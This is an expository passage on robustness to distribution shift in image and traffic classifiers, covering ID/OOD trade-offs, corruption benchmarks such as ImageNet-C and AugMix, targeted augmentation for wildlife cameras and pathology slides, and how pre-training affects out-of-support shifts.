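A small linear model shows how a rise and a fall can occur together. Teney and colleagues combine a reliable feature with a spurious one that is a noisy copy of the label. With one feature of each kind, the label is $y=x+\varepsilon$ and the spurious feature is $s=y+\alpha n$, where $\varepsilon$ and $n$ are independent noise with variance 1. The copy is noisier in the target, so $\alpha$ is larger there. A model that predicts $(1-b)x+bs$ has a mean squared error of

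$$(1-b)^2+\alpha^2b^2.$$

For illustration, let $\alpha$ be 0.5 in training and 2 in the target.

| Reliance on the spurious feature, $b$ | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

A little reliance on the spurious feature reduces both ID and OOD error, but beyond $b=0.2$, ID error continues to fall while OOD error rises. Ordinary training moves $b$ toward 0.8, and selecting models by ID validation error would favor the same value.

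Teney and colleagues found a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. It was clear on Waterbirds and on a collection of research papers from different years. The trade-off appeared both between training methods and between stages of the same training run, so ID validation was also a poor guide to when to stop training.

These results are compatible with the high correlations Zaveri found between validation and target accuracy, because Zaveri's 64 combinations included many poor ones. The trade-offs appear among models that already do well on the source data. They can also be unimportant in practice. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, choosing settings with target data raised average accuracy on DomainNet and NICO++ only slightly.

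### Choosing by the worst group

Hyperparameters can change accuracy under shift by tens of points, but choosing the right values requires some knowledge of which features will remain reliable. Group labels on the validation images can provide that knowledge. In Waterbirds, a group is a combination of bird type and background, such as water birds on land. A developer with these labels can choose the hyperparameters that give the highest accuracy on the worst group instead of the highest average accuracy.

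The two scores can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that 950 of 1,000 validation images show birds in their usual surroundings and the other 50 show them elsewhere.

| Setting | Usual surroundings | Unusual surroundings | Average over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 60% | 95.2% |
| B | 95% | 85% | 94.5% |

Model A is less than a point better than B on average accuracy but 25 points worse on worst-group accuracy. If unusual surroundings become common in the target, choosing by the average is a serious mistake. The learning rate may be one of the hyperparameters that matter here. Barsbey and colleagues report that earlier work by Idrissi and colleagues found it the most likely to affect robustness to spurious correlations.

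The worst-group score is noisy when the group is small. With 50 images and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about five points, so the score could not reliably separate settings that differ by two or three points. Someone must also name and label the relevant attribute, and the validation set must contain examples of every group. Labels for the five hospitals in Camelyon17, for example, can't show how a network would respond to a sixth hospital's stain.

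For shifts that the source data do not contain, D'Amour and Heller recommend stress tests designed around the intended use, such as testing on images from another camera. A developer who expects pixelated photographs can pixelate the validation images and choose the network that does best on them. That network may still be no better than the others on blurred photographs.

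## Augmentation against corrupted photographs

Augmentation changes how a network is trained, unlike simply picking a network that copes with pixelated photographs. Researchers use it in the hope that the network will also handle alterations nobody planned for. Corrupted photographs are a good way to test this, because researchers can produce many different shifts by computer while keeping the objects and labels the same.

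### ImageNet-C and the transfer between kinds of noise

The usual benchmark is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It contains the ImageNet validation photographs corrupted in 15 ways, each at five severities. Three of the corruptions are types of noise, four are types of blur, four are weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four are digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression).

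Fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

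The mean corruption error (mCE) is a network's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions and given as a percentage. A ResNet50 had an mCE of 76.7, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. But it also made far fewer errors on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted the clean error before dividing, newer networks were hardly more robust than AlexNet. Their gains in OOD accuracy were mostly what the linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy would predict.

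Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, and ask anyone who does so to disclose it. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues show why this matters in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They trained networks from scratch on photographs of 16 kinds of object, using one distortion per network. Each network beat human observers by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on, but the training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt on other distortions.

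The clearest failure to generalize was between types of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. Informally, people find it about equally easy to recognize objects through either, but a network trained on one scored close to the chance level of 6% on the other. Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. A single network trained on eight distortions did well on all of them but scored only 11–14% on the kind of noise left out, compared with above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

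### AugMix, step by step

If networks memorise particular distortions, more varied ones might help. This is the idea behind AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, built from simple operations such as rotating a photograph, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of shades. They left out noise, blur and every operation that overlapped with an ImageNet-C corruption, including changes of contrast and brightness. For each training photograph $x$, AugMix works as follows:

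1. It makes three altered copies $c_1(x),c_2(x),c_3(x)$, each with a chain of one to three randomly chosen operations.
2. It draws random weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that sum to 1 and averages the copies pixel by pixel.
3. It draws a random number $m$ between 0 and 1 and blends the average with the original,

$$x_{\mathrm{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x).$$

Averaging several short chains of operations keeps the result closer to the original photograph than applying one long chain, which would also give variety but can make the photograph unrecognisable.

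AugMix makes two such blends of every photograph and also changes the loss. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the class probabilities that the network gives for the original and the two blends, and let $M$ be their average. The training loss is

$$\ell(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\|\,M),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The second term is zero only if all three predictions agree. If the network gave "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in a choice between dog and cat, the term would be about 0.14 times $\lambda$.

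With a ResNet50, AugMix lowered the mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and the clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The gain depends on the baseline, since Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet50 had the same clean error but an mCE of only 76.7. The gain over that network would be about 8 points instead of 12. Clean accuracy changed little, so most of the gain probably counts as effective robustness.

On CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of the benchmark, Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts separately:

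| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with the consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains, without the consistency loss | 13.1% |
| Mixed chains and consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% |

Random variety accounts for most of the improvement. More blending is not always better, however: adding mixup to AugMix raised the error to 13.3%.

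On ImageNet-C, corruption error fell most on contrast, from 79 to 58, and motion blur, from 84 to 66, even though Hendrycks and colleagues had deliberately kept contrast changes and blur out of training.

### Measuring the similarity between augmentations and corruptions

The gain on motion blur may arise because averaging several shifted copies of a photograph makes it look blurred. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that excluding the exact test corruptions is not enough, because a different augmentation can produce nearly the same images.

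To measure this, they describe an alteration $t$ by its average effect on the last hidden layer $\hat f$ of a network trained with ordinary augmentation,

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

They then take a large sample $\mathbb{A}$ of alterations from an augmentation method and find the one closest to the average effect of a corruption,

$$d=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert.$$

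The distance to the closest training example is a better guide than the average distance because a few similar examples are enough. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

They trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations and compared this distance with the error on each CIFAR-10-C corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was low for brightness, perhaps because the network's features represent overall brightness poorly.

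Such a correlation suggests that augmentation may do much less against corruptions unlike those in the benchmark. Mintun and colleagues tested this by building 30 new corruptions and keeping the ten least similar to ImageNet-C. They chose severities at which a ResNet50 with default augmentation made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and fixed the selection procedure before looking at how other augmentations performed. The corruptions in the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, include sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns laid over the photographs.

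| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

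(These are plain error rates, so they are not comparable with mCE. The DeepAugment networks also had somewhat different training settings.)

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a random square of the image, kept one eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept about 60%. The new corruptions are not simply harder, because five networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent rise in error, and two of them did about three points better on the new set.

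The remaining gains were uneven. AugMix cut the error on bright "inverse sparkles" by only 0.3 points, but on one kind of noise by 25. That noise resembles impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues suspect that their measure wrongly classed it as dissimilar. Without that noise and the checkerboard pattern, AugMix's gain falls to about three points, and the gains of AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian almost vanish.

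Mintun and colleagues also argue that researchers who design augmentations are in effect training on one small set of alterations and testing on another, so they need a third set for validation when tuning. The extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C are too similar to its test corruptions to be used for this.

### Does augmentation add inputs or remove features?

One explanation for these results is that augmentation makes the training data cover more inputs. Zhang and colleagues' convex-hull argument and Wiles and colleagues' view of augmentation as a way to imitate missing data are both based on this idea. It explains why a network trained on one type of noise can fail on another, and why the distance to the nearest augmented image predicts the error.

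Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead describe augmentation as "feature removal" in their discussion of DomainBed, because the more a developer varies a feature without changing the label, the less the network relies on it. If the developer is lucky, the removed feature is one whose link with the label changes between domains.

Stylized ImageNet fits this account better. It repaints photographs in the style of other pictures, which makes surface texture useless for recognising the object. Its images look nothing like noise or blur, as Mintun and colleagues point out, yet training on them lowered the error on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points. A network that no longer relies on fine texture presumably loses less accuracy when a corruption destroys it. The consistency loss in AugMix also supports this account. It penalises the network for changing its prediction when an image is altered, and it lowered the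 error further with the same kinds of altered images.

Removing a feature can also do harm, because the feature may be useful. Colour jitter, which changes colours at random, makes a good example. Suppose that an object's shape and colour each equal the label (1 or −1) plus independent normal noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for shape and 0.5 for colour. The best linear classifier weights each feature by one over its noise variance, which gives shape a weight of 1 and colour a weight of 4. Jitter with standard deviation $\tau$ makes colour noisier in training, so the weight of colour falls to $1/(0.25+\tau^2)$. On new images without jitter, the accuracies would be:

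| Jitter in training, $\tau$ | Weight of colour | Accuracy if colour keeps its meaning | Accuracy if colour reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 95.3% | 57.4% |
| Very large | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Heavy colour jitter lowers performance by almost 15 points when the labels are two bird species with different plumage, because colour still distinguishes the species after the shift. The same jitter prevents a severe drop in performance when the link between colour and label is specific to the training set, as in Coloured MNIST. Tuning on ID validation data would select no jitter in both cases.

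This is a calculation, not an experiment, but Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the same danger with a photograph of a bird that becomes a different species when recoloured. In their tests, Stylized ImageNet, which removes texture, raised the error on clean photographs from 23.9% to 27.2%. The increase is not always this large. Mintun and colleagues found that adding many irrelevant augmentations raised the error much less than adding a few relevant ones lowered it.

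A related effect appears when developers alter training data specifically to mislead a classifier. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows in a simple theoretical model that such alterations can make a network rely either more or less on a spurious feature, depending partly on which feature separates the classes more easily. The paper's experiments use only artificial data.

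Both accounts are probably partly right. The coverage account is more useful when the developer can imitate the expected damage, while the feature-removal account gives some reason to hope for robustness to damage that looks quite different from the augmentations.

### Generated images and style transfer

Augmentation is still one of the main defences against corruption, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). Newer methods often use other neural networks to alter or create training images. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) combines a million images from a diffusion model (a kind of image generator), style transfer from paintings, and TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation to each image. The table gives accuracies on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

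| Training | Clean images | TinyImageNet-C | TinyImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| Generated images | 73.4% | 33.4% | 39.9% |
| TrivialAugment | 68.0% | 39.6% | 37.4% |
| All three ingredients | 73.1% | 49.3% | 44.7% |

Generated images alone helped about equally on both sets of corruptions and even more on clean images, which looks like movement along the line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under shift. TrivialAugment added 15 points on the usual corruptions and 6 on the dissimilar ones, much the same pattern Mintun and colleagues found. In a separate comparison, style transfer alone added 10 points on TinyImageNet-C and only 2 on clean images.

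Some of the benefit of the generated images may come from outside data. The generator for TinyImageNet was trained on a version of the full ImageNet, which contains many more photographs. On CIFAR-10, generated images alone added only 1.2 points on both clean images and the usual corruptions, although Siedel and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to the dataset's simplicity.

Repainting the generated images made them less realistic by the standard measure but more useful for training. Siedel and colleagues suggest that generators reproduce shapes well but textures badly, and that replacing the textures therefore removes a misleading feature. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports something similar for networks that label every pixel. Applying one style per image left a convolutional network about as robust as using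 no style transfer, but robustness improved as the image was divided into more cells with different styles, up to 16.

These methods have their own hyperparameters, and clean validation images are a poor guide to setting them. Siedel and colleagues found that the best robustness generally required a higher share of repainted images than the best clean accuracy did. Generated images also bias the validation score. The generator was trained on the whole training set, including the part held back for validation, so the score is too high and favours using too many generated images.

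Variety among the generated images also matters. In *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that generators produce too many typical examples of each class. Selecting realistic but less typical images gave higher accuracy on corrupted photographs than selecting at random. It also raised ordinary accuracy, by 0.5 to 1.2 points on ImageNet with three million added images, so the robustness gain may again be partly what the higher ordinary accuracy would predict.

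Augmentation can still help a pre-trained network. Siedel and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, and their combination raised its accuracy on TinyImageNet-C from 54.6% to 62.0%. Accuracy on the dissimilar corruptions rose less, from 56.0% to 59.4%.

### When the corruptions are already in the training data

Web datasets with billions of images contain many examples of blur, noise and JPEG damage, so ImageNet-C is no longer a clear test of whether networks trained on them are robust to unfamiliar images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points this out and introduces six stranger distortions, such as mosaics of small pictures and stickers pasted over the object, which are unlikely to occur even in datasets of this size.

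A large vision transformer with web-scale pre-training recognised 99.8% of clean photographs from 16 classes, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the photographs with stickers. Fine-tuning on these exact distortions raised the scores to 80.6% and 67.4%, so the damaged images still contained enough information to recognise most of them. As in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues seven years earlier, training on the test distortion worked far better than anything a developer could have done without knowing that distortion.

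Familiarity with a distortion cannot fully explain robustness to it, though. The best of the models that Li, Klein and colleagues tested matched or beat the best of 19 human observers on most of the new distortions, which the models had probably never seen. In 2018, people were still more robust than networks to nearly every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tried.

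## Augmentation for wildlife cameras and tumour slides

Computer programs generate the distortions in ImageNet-C and LAION-C, so a developer who knows which distortions are used can train on all of them. Nobody has a program that reproduces the move to a new forest or hospital, but a developer can look at how images from the existing cameras or hospitals differ and alter the training images in the same ways. On two WILDS datasets, iWildCam and Camelyon17, this worked much better than general-purpose augmentation.

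### What changes between cameras and between hospitals

iWildCam contains 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic cameras in several countries. The task is to name the species in each photograph or to recognise that it is empty, as about a third are. Koh and colleagues trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 others. A camera stays in one place, so all its photographs have nearly the same background. Between cameras, the light, colours, angle, vegetation and mix of species change, but an impala still looks like an impala.

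The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each species. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of photographs labelled "impala" that show one) and recall (the share of impala photographs that get that label). Ordinary training scored 47.0 out of 100 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from the new cameras.

Camelyon17 contains ten slides from each of five hospitals. Three hospitals provide the training data and a fourth the validation data. Koh and colleagues kept the fifth for the test because its slides looked the most different. To check whether these slides were simply harder, they moved one of the ten into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so unfamiliarity must explain a good part of the original drop in accuracy.

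Tuning made less difference. When Koh and colleagues chose settings using data from the fourth hospital instead of ID validation data, accuracy at the fifth was 4.5 points higher. Results varied so much between random seeds that even this gain is uncertain. On iWildCam, the gain from OOD validation was 1.2 points.

### Which features to vary

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) sorts image features by whether they vary between domains and whether they help predict the label across all domains.

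| | Similar in every domain | Varies between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Helps predict the label | The animal itself | Habitat; cell features linked to cancer stage |
| Does not help | Direction the animal faces | Particular trees; stain colour |

Their method, which they call targeted augmentation, randomises only the features in the bottom right cell. Generic augmentations such as flips mostly vary features that are already similar across domains. Methods that try to remove every difference between domains remove too much, including habitat. African elephants live in Kenyan savanna and not in Guatemalan forest, and when an animal is blurred or half hidden, the habitat may be the best clue to its species. Similarly, two of the training hospitals have mostly patients with earlier-stage cancer, while nearly half of the third hospital's patients are at a later stage, and the stage affects how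 the tumour cells look.

A network can learn from a feature that doesn't help because chance correlations are common when there are few cameras. If the only two savanna cameras both have a fallen log in view, the log predicts savanna animals in the training data. Thousands more photographs from the same two cameras would not break this correlation, but adding more cameras would.

Gao and colleagues work this out for linear regression with unlimited examples from each of $D$ training domains. Let $p$ be the number of features that vary between domains, and let $C$ be the extra squared error from ignoring all of them. If $D<p$, the expected errors above the best achievable are

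$$E_{\text{none}}\ge C\Big(1-\frac{D}{p}\Big),\qquad E_{\text{all}}=C,\qquad E_{\text{targeted}}=O\!\Big(\frac{\log D}{D}\Big),$$

for no augmentation, for randomising all $p$ features, and for randomising only the useless ones. The last result also requires enough domains relative to the number of useful features. Generic augmentation gives the same model as none, since it only makes up for a shortage of examples and here there is no shortage.

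The simulations use 5 useful and 500 useless features. With these values and 250 domains, about as many as iWildCam has training cameras, the bounds give an extra error of at least 50% of $C$ without augmentation and at most 3.4% of $C$ with targeted augmentation. Real photographs don't fit a linear model, and nobody can count their features, so the size of the gap means little for iWildCam. But the number of domains still limits what a network can learn, no matter how many photographs each one contains.

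### Pasting animals onto other backgrounds

For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut out the animal using an outline that earlier researchers had produced with detection software. They then pasted it onto a random empty photograph from a training camera that had recorded the same species, and kept the label. This changed the trees and rocks but usually kept the habitat plausible. For Camelyon17, they varied the stain, as described below.

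| Training | iWildCam, ID F1 | iWildCam, OOD F1 | Camelyon17, ID accuracy | Camelyon17, OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| Mixup | 45.5 | 28.9 | 86.9% | 69.4% |
| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 | 94.9% | 75.3% |
| Targeted augmentation | 50.2 | 36.5 | 96.7% | 90.5% |

On iWildCam, RandAugment changed the network's ID and OOD scores together, following the line that Miller and colleagues had fitted to such scores. Pasting added effective robustness, meaning that it raised the OOD score above what that line predicts from the ID score.

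To test the importance of habitat, Gao and colleagues also pasted animals onto empty photographs from any training camera, which gave an OOD score of 34.7. Changing the background at all therefore accounted for 4.5 points of the 6.3-point gain, and keeping the habitat plausible accounted for the other 1.8. Randomising everything did better than the theory would suggest, but the theory assumes unlimited photographs. In simulations with few examples and few domains, randomising everything also beat no augmentation.

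Habitat mattered more in recordings of bird calls, where each microphone is a domain. Gao and colleagues pasted calls onto other background recordings and varied the loudness settings. The OOD score rose from 27.8 to 33.7 with backgrounds from anywhere, and to 37.8 with backgrounds from the same region. The ID scores were 76.0 and 75.6 respectively, so ID validation would have slightly favoured the version with the lower OOD score. ID validation would have been a better guide for the photographs and slides, where the targeted method also had the highest ID score.

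### Why stain jitter can help where colour jitter hurt

Pathologists usually treat tissue with two dyes, as Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, explain. Hematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. The augmentation that Gao and colleagues used estimates how much of each dye a pixel contains, changes the amounts, and converts the result back into a colour:

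$$S=-\log(x)\,M^{-1},\qquad x'=\exp\!\big(-(\alpha S+\beta)M\big).$$

Here $x$ is the pixel's brightness in red, green and blue, as a fraction of full brightness. The fixed matrix $M$ describes which colours each dye absorbs, and $S$ gives the amounts of dye. The random multiplier $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the random shift $\beta$ is close to 0. If $\alpha$ is 1.1 for hematoxylin, a nucleus that let through 40% of the red light now lets through 36.5%, as if the slide had taken up 10% more dye. The multiplier leaves unstained glass white.

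In Wiles and colleagues' experiments, the random colour changes that lowered accuracy on Camelyon17 came from RandAugment's colour operation, which in standard implementations makes all the colours in an image more or less vivid. Making them less vivid moves tissue towards grey, whereas a slide with less dye is closer to white. The operation also cannot change one dye without changing the other.

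This mismatch with real stains is probably not the whole explanation, because Tellez and colleagues recommend either stain jitter or ordinary changes of hue and saturation. They trained networks for four tasks on slides from one medical centre and tested them on slides with unfamiliar stains, mostly from other laboratories. The stronger of their two hue settings can turn pink tissue green, a change that no laboratory's staining produces. A network trained on such images may still learn to ignore colour and use the shape of the cells. Unrealistic colours are evidently not always harmful, and the strength and type of the change probably matter too.

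*Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (Hong, 2026) reports accuracy on Camelyon17 for whole slides, which is not comparable with the accuracy for patches above. Ordinary training scored 63.9%, strong stain jitter 88.4%, and RandStainNA, another stain augmentation, 85.2%. Hong's method, which searches for stain changes that are difficult for the network, within limits calculated from the variation between centres, scored 93.9%. Its standard deviation between seeds was 1.6 points, against 7.3 for strong jitter.

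But when *MorphGen* (2025) trained on one hospital at a time and tested on the others, RandStainNA averaged 63.6%, hardly better than the 62.4% from ordinary training. RandStainNA takes its new colours from the statistics of the training slides, so a single hospital probably gives it too little variation. A method that directs the network towards the shape and arrangement of cells averaged 95.4%.

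Stain jitter adds less to a network with strong pre-training. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, pre-trained on captioned images from the web. It scored 96.0% at the new hospital without stain jitter and 97.1% with it. Their smaller network, which had no pre-training, scored 90.5% even with stain jitter. On iWildCam, pasting raised CLIP's score from 43.5 to 45.5.

### Malicious network traffic

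The same idea works for data that are not images or sounds. Yan, Lang and Li (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection*, studied programs that classify internet connections as harmless or malicious from sequences of packet sizes, sometimes with the times between packets. The training data often come from small artificial networks and contain shortcuts. In one popular dataset, 89% of the connections made by a botnet (a group of hijacked computers) contain three successive packets of 60, 182 and 60 bytes, a pattern that a single lost packet would break. Of all the connections with this pattern, 93% come from the botnet.

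Yan and colleagues assume that a different network changes the details of a packet sequence but not its overall trend. They use a Fourier transform to separate the trend, which is made up of slow waves, from the details, which are made up of fast waves. Their augmentation first shifts and alters a few packets, as a real network might. It then divides two sequences of the same class into short windows and combines the slow waves of one with the fast waves of the other. For sequences from different classes, it uses ordinary mixup. In a preliminary test, neural networks trained only on the slower half of the waves did about as well under shift as those trained on all of them, and better than those trained only on the faster half.

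They tested ten detectors on six shifts. The table gives F1 for four of these combinations.

| Detector | Shift | OOD, without | OOD, with | ID, without | ID, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | New servers and attack tool | 56.9 | 91.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| TMWF | Different network | 0 | 49.6 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| Whisper | Real traffic, 11 weeks later | 25.5 | 63.4 | 15.2 | 73.7 |
| LSTM | Real traffic, 11 weeks later | 75.0 | 76.2 | 90.1 | 90.9 |

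The first row is the most impressive because the gain under shift came with almost no loss on ID data. The Whisper detector's gain looks similar, but it is mainly a general improvement rather than added robustness, since without augmentation the detector failed on ID data too. Most other detectors gained at most a few points on real traffic.

The augmentation often lowered the ID score by less than three points, and sometimes raised it. The large losses came from the move between two networks, where the LSTM's ID score fell from 83.8 to 57.3. The size of that loss is uncertain because the ID test set has only 81 malicious connections. Even so, a developer who used ID validation to decide whether to augment TMWF would have decided against it, and would have kept a detector that found nothing useful on the new network.

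More false alarms can be another drawback. For the transformer in the first row, the share of harmless connections flagged as malicious rose from 0.4% to 1.1%. On a network with a million harmless connections a day, that would be about 7,000 more false alarms daily. Yan and colleagues suggest adjusting the alarm threshold on validation data, but the right threshold may change under a new shift.

### Knowing what will change

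All these methods depend on someone's judgement about what will vary. Koh and colleagues keep a separate leaderboard for Camelyon17 entries that use colour-specific methods or pre-training, because these entries do not test whether a general training algorithm can identify the stain problem unaided. Stain jitter does not specifically address scanner blur or thicker tissue sections. Yan and colleagues warn that their method may fail on connections whose overall trend differs from the training data.

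A developer can also be wrong about what will stay the same. Pasting animals only onto plausible habitats encourages a network to use habitat to identify species, which should help as long as species stay where they are. If a species spreads into a new region, relying on habitat could make the network less likely to identify it correctly. Gao and colleagues consider sudden exchanges of animals between continents unlikely, which seems a reasonable assumption for wildlife cameras.

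The training data can sometimes supply the necessary knowledge in place of an expert. Gao and colleagues' pasting method used the species recorded by each camera as a substitute for its location, and scored 36.5, against 36.7 when they matched backgrounds by country. Differences between the training domains can also show what is likely to vary. If slides from three hospitals are three different shades of pink, slides from a fourth will probably have their own shade. But if a feature happens to be the same in every training domain, the data don't show how it might vary. For example, slides from three hospitals that use the same scanner don't show what another scanner would change.

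## ImageNet copies and sketches: which failures pre-training repairs

Pre-training lets a developer use a larger, more general dataset that may contain variation missing from the training domains, without having to guess what will vary. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose a rule for telling which shifts pre-training can help with.

They took 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and 55 networks pre-trained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. They fitted the usual line between ID and OOD accuracy to the first group and measured how far the pre-trained networks were above it on two new test sets. On ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the ImageNet classes, some pre-trained networks did much better than the line predicted. On ImageNetV2, the replica that Taori and colleagues used, none had an effective robustness above 1.80 percentage points. The largest of these networks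 had a billion parameters and had been pre-trained on two billion captioned images, so a lack of scale probably doesn't explain the ImageNetV2 result.

### What the starting weights can change

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the difference with logistic regression, which gives an input $x$ the score $w^\top x$ and predicts the label 1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. Training minimises

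$$L(w)=\sum_{(x,y)}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x}\big).$$

Suppose that the training inputs all lie in a subspace $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that is smaller than the whole space, and that the loss has a minimum. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a suitable learning rate then ends at

$$\hat w = w^*_{\mathrm{ref}}+\mathrm{proj}_{W_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\perp}}\,w_{\mathrm{init}}.$$

The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to every training input.

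The main step of the proof is that the gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. Every update therefore lies in $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the perpendicular part of the weights keeps its starting value. Inside $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the loss has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any start.

For example, let the first of two coordinates describe an animal's shape and the second how dark the photograph is, with 0 for daylight. All four training inputs are at $(1,0)$, and three have the label 1 and one has the label −1. The second weight is always multiplied by zero, so training never changes it. The first weight minimises $3\ln(1+e^{-w_1})+\ln(1+e^{w_1})$, which gives $e^{w_1}=3$ and $w_1=\ln 3\approx1.10$. The model then assigns the label 1 a probability of 75%, its share of the training labels.

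| Start | Final weights | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | (1.10, −0.8) | 1.10 | −0.50 |
| Pre-trained | (1.10, 2) | 1.10 | 5.10 |

The two models agree on daylight photographs, whatever their starting weights, but give opposite answers on the dark photograph at $(1,2)$. If the correct label for that photograph is 1, pre-training has repaired the failure.

If the right label is −1, pre-training has caused a failure. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a real case from earlier work by Salman and colleagues. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which does not, were still highly sensitive to tennis balls in a picture, while networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were not.

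A shift from day to night is like the move to $(1,2)$. If indoor cats and outdoor dogs only become rarer, however, the shift is in-support and the starting weights have no influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that pre-training can help a model extrapolate but cannot correct a bias in the task data.

The starting weights matter if the correlation is complete, with every training cat indoors and every training dog outdoors. In the theorem, a few outdoor cats and indoor dogs can remove the starting weights' influence.

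### Tints, flips and drawings

To test the rule on images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways.

| Shift | Training images | Target images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour specific to their class, half a random colour | All have a random colour | In-support |
| Label frequencies | 500 classes supply 20% of images, the other 500 supply 80% | The same classes supply 80% and 20% | In-support |
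| Unseen tint | No tint | Random colour | Out-of-support |
| Vertical flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

They fine-tuned two pre-trained vision transformers, CLIP and AugReg, both with and without linear probing first. Effective robustness was substantial on both out-of-support shifts and close to zero on both in-support ones. The baseline was a single network measured at different points in its training. This is less convincing than a baseline of 78 separate networks, although Miller and colleagues had found that stopping training early moves a network along the usual line.

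Choosing learning rates by ID validation removed CLIP's effective robustness to the spurious tint. With very low rates or few passes through the data, CLIP had substantial effective robustness, because it stayed close to the pre-trained model, which had not learned to link tint with class. But these settings generally gave lower accuracy on both the original and the shifted images, so ID validation still selected the better network.

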